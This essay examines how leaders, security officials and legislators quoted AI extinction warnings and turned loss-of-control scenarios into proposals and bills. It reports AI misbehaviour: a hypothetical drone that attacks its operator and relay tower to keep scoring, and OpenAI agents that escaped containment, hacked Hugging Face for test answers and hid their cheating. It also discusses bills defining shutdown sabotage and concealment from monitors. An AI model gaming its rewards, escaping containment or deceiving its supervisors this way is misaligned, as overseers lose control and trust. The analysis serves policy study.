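Guterres changed the statement the most, in a press briefing on 12 June 2023 titled *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had asked for the risk to be made a priority, but he reported them as judging how large it was. He also left out pandemics and presented the warning as one about generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, although the organisers' press release had referred to "advanced, future AI systems".

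"On a par" could mean equally likely or equally harmful. The signatories gave no likelihood, so the phrase may exaggerate the chance of disaster. It may also understate the damage, because a nuclear war that left survivors would do less harm than extinction. Later in the briefing, an Al Jazeera reporter reminded Guterres that he had quoted experts on a risk "as high as nuclear war", and Guterres did not correct him.

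The change began before Guterres spoke. The Center for AI Safety headlined its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose opened his report with the phrase "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". A speechwriter who read only that headline or Roose's opening would have come away with the comparison.

The briefing was mainly about lies and hatred on social media. Guterres opened with the warning, then said that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". He gave his AI proposals when reporters asked for them. He would set up an advisory body, and he liked the idea of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though only member states could create one. Altman and two colleagues had suggested a similar agency about a week before the extinction statement appeared, and Altman had recently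 met senior UN managers. The statement gave Guterres a reason for the agency, but he probably got the design elsewhere.

Five weeks later, Guterres (2023) was more careful in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*. He dropped the comparison with nuclear war and said that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He now welcomed calls for a new UN body and offered three models for it: the atomic energy agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards; and the UN's climate science panel, which summarises research. He also remarked that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross borders and leave very little trace, which is a serious difficulty for inspectors.

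On 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) read the full 22-word statement to the European Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* and correctly attributed it to hundreds of developers, academics and experts. She quoted it without hedging, just after telling members not to underestimate "the very real threats", and then said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected. But she did not mention extinction again or explain how it might happen.

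She proposed guardrails, governance and "guiding innovation". The guardrails were the AI Act, which the Commission had put forward in 2021, two years before the statement. For governance, she wanted a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, similar to the one on climate. The part she announced as new was a scheme to let start-ups train models on Europe's public supercomputers. This was an odd thing to announce a minute or two after reading out a warning about human extinction, though not hypocritical, because a start-up's model was unlikely to be among the most capable.

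Sunak's quotation in October was just as exact, and he surrounded it with far more reassurance.

| Speaker and date | Audience | Quotation | Hedge | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres, 12 June 2023 | Reporters at the UN | Paraphrase; priority becomes size | None about likelihood; warns against neglecting present harms | Advisory body; perhaps an agency like the atomic energy one |
| von der Leyen, 13 September 2023 | European Parliament | Complete | None | AI Act, global panel, supercomputers for start-ups |
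| Sunak, 26 October 2023 | Royal Society | Complete | Unlikely, and some experts think it will never happen | Safety institute and global panel; no rush to regulate |

Von der Leyen quoted the statement and wanted the AI Act adopted "as soon as possible". Six weeks later Sunak read out the same sentence, then explained why Britain would not hurry to make laws. Neither misused it, because the signatories had called for the danger to be given priority and deliberately left out any argument about whether a law, a laboratory or an inspectorate would reduce it. The one proposal that von der Leyen and Sunak shared, a scientific panel, would have postponed the choice between such measures.

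A week after quoting the statement correctly in a speech, Sunak said at Bletchley that there was a case that AI "may pose a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", according to The National (2023). The Independent had already made the same change in the title of its report on the earlier speech, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023). After the summit he told an interviewer that leaders should act "even if it's a small possibility", as LBC's *We owe it to our children to grip AI risks ‘early enough’* reports. So he seems to have meant that the harm could be as large as that of a nuclear war, not that it was as likely. This is a reasonable view, but the statement's signatories hadn't expressed it.

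### Did the statement change anything?

Sunak had shared the statement online soon after it came out and written that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Britain announced its summit within two weeks. The statement may well have helped prompt the summit, though officials could already have been planning one.

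The evidence from Washington is weaker. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier, and that the Biden administration's new research plan called for work on "existential risk" from AGI. The newsletter rightly presented this as a rapid change of attitude, but the administration published the plan a week before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused it.

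A few politicians signed the statement themselves, including Ted Lieu, the California congressman who later promoted a kill-switch bill; Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister; and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Signing is a stronger commitment than quoting, since signatories can't later say they were only reporting what experts think.

Other signatories presented the statement to officials themselves. One of them, commenting under the LessWrong post *Statement on AI Extinction*, says that talks to government officials almost always include a slide with the full text and a selection of the names. The names are more persuasive than the text.

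### Authority without an argument

The most detailed criticism of the statement came the day after its publication, when the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They said that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an immediate threat and that the pandemic was not over. They argued that if the signatories believed current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was a long way off, in which case governments should give more weight to the harm AI was already doing.

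The point about urgency was a good one in 2023, because nobody could tell from the statement whether the signatories had five years in mind or fifty. The point about data centres is weaker. It is convenient but not absurd for an executive to believe both that the race is dangerous and that leaving it would only hand the lead to somebody else.

Others asked how AI would cause extinction. In *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, the computer scientist Nello Cristianini thought that such wording was bound to cause alarm, so its writers should be more specific. Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected the signatories but didn't understand how it would happen, and he later told Schumer's forum much the same.

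The organisers reply that they never meant the statement to be an argument. In the preamble they say they want to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously. Common knowledge here means that people hold a view and know that others hold it too. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in the field had worried only in private and that the statement was a "coming-out" for some of them. The Center for AI Safety answered the charge of ignoring present harms by saying that some remedies, such as making developers legally liable for the damage their systems do, address both those harms and the most severe risks.

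Signatories also made the argument elsewhere. On his website Bengio breaks the risk down into probabilities that readers can fill in for themselves. Something dangerous must first become possible (A). At least one of two developments must then follow (B or C), one of which is that an AI acquires a goal of self-preservation or subgoals of its own. Finally, society's existing defences must fail, where D is the chance that they hold. The risk is then

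P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that B or C happens, assuming they are independent once A has happened. Someone who answers 50% for A, 20% for B, 10% for C and 80% for D gets 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.2, or 2.8%. Bengio also specifies that regulation stays as it is, a condition nobody is known to have stated at Schumer's forum. A sceptic can say which of the four numbers is wrong, which isn't possible with the extinction statement.

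Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak all chose to quote the extinction statement, which had famous signatories. The statement shows that many people who understand the technology are worried, but it is poor evidence of how widespread that worry is, because the signatories chose themselves. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with signatories Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign. Of the three leaders, only Sunak told his audience that experts disagreed.

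### The 2025 statement asks for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, published another short text, this one with a policy. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Several leading AI companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, so signing the statement means opposing their stated goal.

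The call to ban superintelligence still attracted a wide range of people. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories and described the call as building on the Center's 2023 extinction statement.

On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, asked the British government about an international moratorium on superintelligence. None of the first five speakers in the debate quoted the 2023 extinction statement, a sign that it had dropped out of use (Hansard, 2026). Hunt relied instead on a warning Amodei had issued that week and a report by the AI Security Institute.

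Baroness Foster did cite the 2025 statement. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she tells the House that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people wanted a prohibition "until there is scientific and public consensus". She kept the demand but made its conditions vaguer by not saying what the consensus should be about. A scientific consensus that superintelligence is dangerous would fit her wording, but the signatories would not want that to end the ban. In the Church Times's report, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, gave the conditions almost word for word but attributed them to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate appeal launched at the UN.

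Hunt and Foster both mentioned Demis Hassabis's statement at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Hunt thought people should take him at his word. Even so, Hassabis's promise depended on everyone else's agreement, which would be hard to get.

A ban was specific enough for peers to disagree about, unlike a "global priority". According to Hansard, Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent, called it unenforceable and wanted a commission on ethics and a consultation on compulsory safety testing. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding international rules "our only hope". Lord Stevenson, from Hunt's party, hoped the minister would confirm that the government had no plan to suppress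 superintelligence.

Ministers kept to more general commitments. Three days before the debate, they had promised to "remain vigilant", with the AI Security Institute watching for paths to superintelligence, according to Hansard. The following week they listed the G7, the G20, the UN and other bodies through which Britain promotes safety standards, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*. These commitments are consistent with the 2023 statement, but the 2025 signatories had asked for a ban.

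## How do security officials and rival governments use AI scenarios?

A moratorium like the one the House of Lords debated works only if every country with advanced AI observes it. Security officials therefore have to weigh the danger of losing control of AI against the danger of falling behind a rival. In 2024 a firm working for the US State Department recommended legal limits on training powerful AI, and a commission set up by Congress recommended a crash programme to build it.

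### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone trained to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike. According to the conference summary quoted by Willison (2023), the drone attacked the operator in the simulation because the operator's refusals were "interfering with its higher mission". Hamilton said the drone then learned that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

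Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids four strikes out of ten. An obedient drone scores 60, and one that kills the operator first scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator makes obedience the better choice, but a drone that cuts the radio link avoids the penalty and still scores 100. The engineers could solve this problem by awarding points only for strikes the operator has approved. Foreseeing every such loophole is much harder in a more complicated task.

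No drone had done any of this. An Air Force spokesperson told The War Zone, in *artificial intelligence enabled drone went full terminator in air force test*, that the scenario was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* explains that on 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the idea came from outside the military. Hamilton stood by his conclusion, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

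Hamilton was right that nobody needs an experiment to see that a badly designed scoring system would reward an attack on the operator. But only an experiment can show whether a real system would find that plan and carry it out, and people shared the story because they thought a real system had. Hamilton himself concluded only that the military should not rely too much on AI.

### The Gladstone report

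The State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American firm run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, to study the security risks of advanced AI. In March 2024 the firm published an action plan called *Defense in Depth*. The brothers wrote the plan with Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who later told the House China committee about superintelligence.

The report described two dangers: people could use AI as a weapon, and AI could escape its developers' control. In the worst case, it said, AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". According to the report, competition between companies made both dangers worse, because a company that stops to make its system safe may fall behind. It recommended that Congress ban training above a set amount of computing power, require permission for somewhat smaller models, and consider banning the release of the most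 powerful models' weights (the numbers that make a trained model work). It also recommended tighter export controls on chips, which people who fear losing the race to China also support.

Their evidence came mainly from conversations with more than 200 people in government, research and AI companies. Interviews can show that employees are worried and that companies have poor security, but they are weak evidence about what future AI will do. They also asked staff at leading laboratories to estimate the chance that an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" would happen in 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and they warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, which is only slight evidence against the 20% estimate, since it still implied an 80% chance of no incident.

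The State Department said the plan did not represent the government's views, and the document carried a disclaimer saying so. News reports still called it "government-commissioned", which was accurate but made it easy to mistake the plan for an official warning. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban on training.

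### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Eight months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made nearly the opposite proposal. Congress set up this bipartisan body to report on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" (a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb) for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

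This proposal is based on a race scenario in which AGI would give its owner a large and perhaps permanent military and economic advantage, China is trying to get it, and America can get it first if the government pays. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered hardly any evidence for this claim, on which the whole recommendation depended.

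There is more evidence for the claim now than in 2024. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The writer has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. However, these companies' ambitions do not show that the Chinese state has started its own Manhattan Project.

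The comparison with the bomb has critics in China too. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (苏若林 and 贾开, 2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on the trap of nuclear analogies, argue that people who compare AI with nuclear technology overlook differences in how the two work and cause harm. They add that a Cold War picture reduces the world to two powers.

A race for AGI could also provoke rival states. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for sole control of advanced AI, and they hope the threat of sabotage will deter everyone from trying. In September 2026 a former national security adviser from the Obama years went further, writing in a report that the United States should consider attacking Chinese data centers to prevent China from reaching AGI (Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official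 Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

### How fear of losing control becomes a reason to race

The argument for racing China to build AI often starts from a reason to slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a version he often hears, in which America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too, and China won't. Many of the people who defended American strategy to Thompson this way had just told him that they were not experts on China.

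Even if they are right about China, they can't conclude that America should race without comparing the danger of a Chinese victory with the danger of losing control of AI. Suppose that racing raises America's chance of being first from 60% to 80%, and that at the slower pace the winner has a 5% chance of losing control. The chance that America wins and stays in control is then 57% at the slower pace (0.6 × 0.95). If racing raises the risk of losing control to 20%, that chance becomes 64%, so racing is better, but if the risk rises to 30%, the chance is 56% and racing is slightly worse. This calculation treats a Chinese victory as no better than a machine takeover. For anyone who thinks a machine takeover would be worse, racing stops being worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

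Canadian officials have tried to consider both dangers together. In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, helped run a one-day workshop for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five futures for 2030 and a response to each. In the table, ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

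| Scenario | Danger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Misuse of AI | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice: advanced AI short of AGI | People gradually lose their place in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable ASIs | War at machine speed | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower: one controllable ASI | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that ASI serves humanity |
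| Rogue ASI | Threat to humanity's existence | Cooperate to prevent uncontrollable ASI |

The commission's Manhattan Project aims at Hyperpower, with America in charge. The Canadian list treats this outcome as dangerous in itself, because whoever controls the AI must also be kept in check. Canadian officials may see this danger more easily than American officials do, since Canada has no realistic chance of winning the race. The meeting's rules barred anyone from revealing who said what, and the final text doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views.

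RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s, recommends committing to neither future. Clark writes in *Import AI 473* that RAND wants the government to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go. This is sensible as long as the options stay open, but a government that waits too long may no longer be able to slow its own companies down.

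### The Pentagon's answer in September 2026

When Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction in September 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told a defence industry conference in Washington that the warnings were little more than a fear of data centers and change, put into well-written tweets. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that he warned against a recurring "doom loop" of predictions about job losses and the end of humanity. He thought competition, industry cooperation and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough.

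Michael explained why people might be afraid but not why they were wrong. Competition is also a strange remedy because, although it rewards companies whose products work reliably, the Gladstone report blamed the same pressure for careless development. Michael also had a reason to play down what Anthropic's staff said. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and Michael said that about 90% of the classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers. He may still have meant what he said, but one official's remarks don't show what the rest of the Pentagon thinks.

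Trump summarized the race scenario a few days later: "Whoever wins AI, wins." In the same post, quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he called the warnings part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the warnings on the same day, calling the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper good global governance, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, explains that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Both governments therefore rejected the researchers' warnings with their own positions in the AI race in mind.

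China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay of his own the day before. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he listed six AI risks, beginning with threats to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Chen was mostly worried about what people could do to the state with AI, and *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that he did not mention human extinction.

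Other Chinese officials were less dismissive than Guo. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers the Anthropic researchers described.

### A warning in *Qiushi*

Two months later, a much starker warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of global AI governance, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. The essay includes the danger in I. J. Good's idea, which an American congressman had read out in 2025 without its condition about control.

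Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs relays his judgement but cautions that the essay may reflect only the journal's view, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress.

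Sheehan's point about the outlet matters because similar words had appeared in the Party's newspaper before. The scientist Zeng Yi told People's Daily (人民日报, 2026) that it was better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into a danger from which it could not return. But Zeng was speaking for himself, and the English version in China Daily, *Superintelligence development* (2026), carried a disclaimer. *Qiushi*, by contrast, printed its warning in an article of its own. Its website repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the warning was probably not an editing oversight.

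Still, the warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan names no model or experiment as evidence. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage such risks alone, then attacks "certain countries" for export controls and for small clubs that exclude poorer nations. The essay calls for red lines and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not call for anyone to slow down. It proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Like von der Leyen's supercomputers, these are reasonable projects that have little to do with the threat.

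In a July commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) had already used loss of control to criticise America. Zhong retells the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and compares them to a pupil who leaves an exam to search the teacher's desk for the answers. The commentary also mentions Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate, the *Terminator* films, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because making them is its only goal. It fairly includes Yann LeCun's objection that people project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong then blames the incident on America's market-led approach and low attention to safety. One accident at one company is weak evidence for that claim, though it is stronger than Hamilton's evidence for his drone story.

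### "It may be too super"

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington on 24 September. That morning Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of superintelligence and to create a channel for reporting incidents, as Stan (2026) describes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

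Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the *Qiushi* essay came out. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the assembled leaders he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to deal with its dangers together and keep it under human control. The next day Trump said that he and Xi agreed on "some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence, "It may be too super." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders wanted people always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

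Trump had ordered his government to call all AI "super intelligence", so by "too super" he may only have meant that AI in general is becoming too powerful, not that machines could far exceed human ability. Even so, the remark is a clear change from September, when he blamed such worries on a conspiracy. A joint guardrail also differs from the global rules he had rejected the day before, because two governments can agree on it without giving power to an international body.

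### Does either side believe the other?

Washington could interpret a Chinese warning about AI in several ways. Beijing might be afraid of losing control of AI and looking for a partner. It might want America to slow down while Chinese companies catch up. Or it might want an end to export controls and a larger role for the AI organisation that China founded in Shanghai in 2026. The *Qiushi* essay fits the last interpretation best, since it says far more about export controls and institutions than about human survival. It fits the second badly, because it doesn't ask America to slow down, and a writer with that aim presumably would have. Genuine fear is also possible, since the essay appeared in Chinese in a journal that Party officials read for guidance, which is an odd place for a message meant only for Americans.

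Neither government has shown much trust in the other's motives. Beijing treated American warnings in September as a way to keep China behind. Only days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, Washington had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). That move doesn't prove that American officials thought the *Qiushi* warning was false, since people who believe AI is dangerous may be even more anxious to keep it from a rival.

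The two sides also describe their agreements differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects" the change and attaches importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). China's short record of the November meeting gives little more detail about the guardrails.

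Actions that require a sacrifice would be more convincing than either side's words. Beijing could restrain a Chinese company that is trying to build a self-training model, and Washington could accept inspections of its own laboratories in return for inspections in China. The incident channel may provide an earlier test. A government that uses it to report a serious accident in one of its own laboratories would reveal a weakness to its rival, which it would be unlikely to do for propaganda.

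## How does a catastrophe scenario become a bill?

To turn a catastrophe scenario into law, legislators have to name the event they fear, define the AI systems that could cause it, decide what people must do or stop doing, and put someone in charge of enforcement. They also have to decide how early in the scenario the law should apply. A law that applies only once the catastrophe is under way may come too late, but one that applies at the first warning sign will probably cover AI that people already use.

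### Keeping AI away from nuclear launch

A machine that starts a nuclear war is a familiar film plot. In spring 2023, Lieu, Beyer and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, introduced a bill on that scenario in the House. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the same bill in the Senate with Sanders and two others.

The short Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), addresses the scenario of an AI launching a nuclear weapon. The sponsors borrowed the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and engage targets without further help from an operator once activated. The bill would bar the government from spending money to use such a weapon to launch a nuclear weapon, or to choose targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control". This means that people control which targets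 the weapon attacks, and when, where and how. The sponsors named no enforcer and set no penalty. They relied on Congress's power over spending, since other laws already punish officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld.

The bill's findings mostly quote existing policy and mention no accident or experiment. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A national commission on AI had advised the government to affirm publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. A president can replace a posture review but needs Congress to repeal a law. The sponsors wanted to protect the launch process "from any future change in policy", according to IFLScience.

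However, their funding ban restated only part of the policy. Suppose an AI system wrongly detects incoming missiles in satellite data, and the president orders a launch in response. The ban would not apply, because people chose the targets and made the decision to launch. It is also unclear whether the ban would apply if an officer took one minute to approve 200 targets picked by an AI. The officer has the final say, but it is debatable whether that amounts to control over the selection.

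Fox News reported in 2023 that Markey tried to attach the ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. His standalone bill went to committee, and LegiScan's *US SB1394* (2023) showed no further progress for the House version by May 2024. The standalone bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The idea got further than the bill, because the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. This provision is a statement of policy, not a ban on spending. A month earlier, Biden and Xi had met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission had wanted this commitment from China, though it came with no way to check whether either side kept it.

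The rule was easy to agree on because nobody had to give anything up. No general, company or voter was asking to let AI launch missiles. Legislators who move on to scenarios about losing control of AI in general have a harder job, because companies are already building the systems that worry them.

### Testing for loss of control

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025 covers any AI system whose developer used more than 10^26 calculations to train it. A data center with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 calculations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that number at full speed. Few companies can afford this, so the bill does not cover small developers. But the threshold measures the size of a training run rather than what the model can do, and a more efficient developer might build an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations. The Energy Department could propose a new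 definition of the systems covered, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

The Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, could require developers in the testing program to hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered model without taking part in the program.

The U.S. Senate text would have the department measure the likelihood of several "adverse AI incidents", including a "loss-of-control scenario", weaponization by a foreign adversary, "scheming behavior" and serious damage to labour markets. A company would break the law if it refused to let the government look for these incidents, but not if its model caused one.

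Broad wording is therefore less dangerous to companies here than it would be in a ban, but it could spoil the results. Breaking any rule set by an operator counts as a loss-of-control scenario. If an assistant ignores one instruction in a thousand, the chance that it ignores at least one of 5,000 is over 99% (1 − 0.999^5000). The department could truthfully report that loss of control was almost certain without telling Congress anything about how likely a model is to resist shutdown.

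The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 fits the same definition but is much more serious. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Hawley and Blumenthal had included this kind of deception under "scheming behavior" ten months earlier, so the statistics would be more useful if the department reported each kind of misbehaviour separately.

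The bill's definition of superintelligence is stricter because a system must meet all three conditions. Today's best models arguably already work alone for long stretches. A coding agent with access to its own software might count as able to escape control by changing itself, since the bill requires only that it "potentially exhibit the capacity" to do so. Most of the argument would be about whether a model matches people across most domains. Somebody would have to decide which tasks count and whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert.

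Even if a model qualified, the bill would not ban it. The department would instead draw up options for Congress, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It would also deliver a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Some of Hawley and Blumenthal's definitions are alarming, but their bill is fairly cautious. They wanted to gather evidence before choosing a policy, which makes sense if they have time.

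### A power to switch AI off

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), Lieu and Moran's draft bill of July 2026, is closer to an emergency law. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut a system down or cut off its users.

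A serious incident includes unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An AI that sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction or hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor also counts, even if nobody dies. So does a "loss-of-control scenario", which Lieu and Moran define more carefully than Hawley and Blumenthal did. In their definition, the AI must be pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context" and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Minor failures, such as a chatbot writing too long an answer, would be hard to fit into this definition.

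After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to respond in proportion to the danger. Lieu argued in an op-ed that Washington had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". The bill therefore asks the department to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or restoring an earlier version. A company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. According to Roll Call (2026), the maximum fines are $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

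The power to issue orders is narrower than the publicity suggested. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes orders against AI that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous". Under the bill's text, however, the department must first determine that an incident "has occurred". Concealment counts as an incident, so the department could still order an early shutdown, but only if somebody notices the concealment.

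The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption is sensible, because a company shouldn't lose its product for finding bad behaviour that it deliberately provoked in a laboratory. But the Hugging Face attack began in a safety exercise. OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was structured testing, and the government could have replied that the test ended when the agents broke into another company. The sponsors may not have had time to consider this example, since their draft is dated 13 July and OpenAI disclosed the attack only days before they introduced the bill on 23 July.

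Two other gaps matter for the scenarios that worry researchers. A start-up that built a powerful model but sold nothing would fall outside the law, and a company cannot switch off a model whose weights other people have already downloaded. Lieu seemed aware of the second gap when he told CNBC that the "advanced closed-weight models", which companies keep on their own computers and where a kill switch could work, were already carrying out hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

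### Banning the steps before superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 bans not only superintelligence but also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would be of little use if, as they fear, nobody could control it by then.

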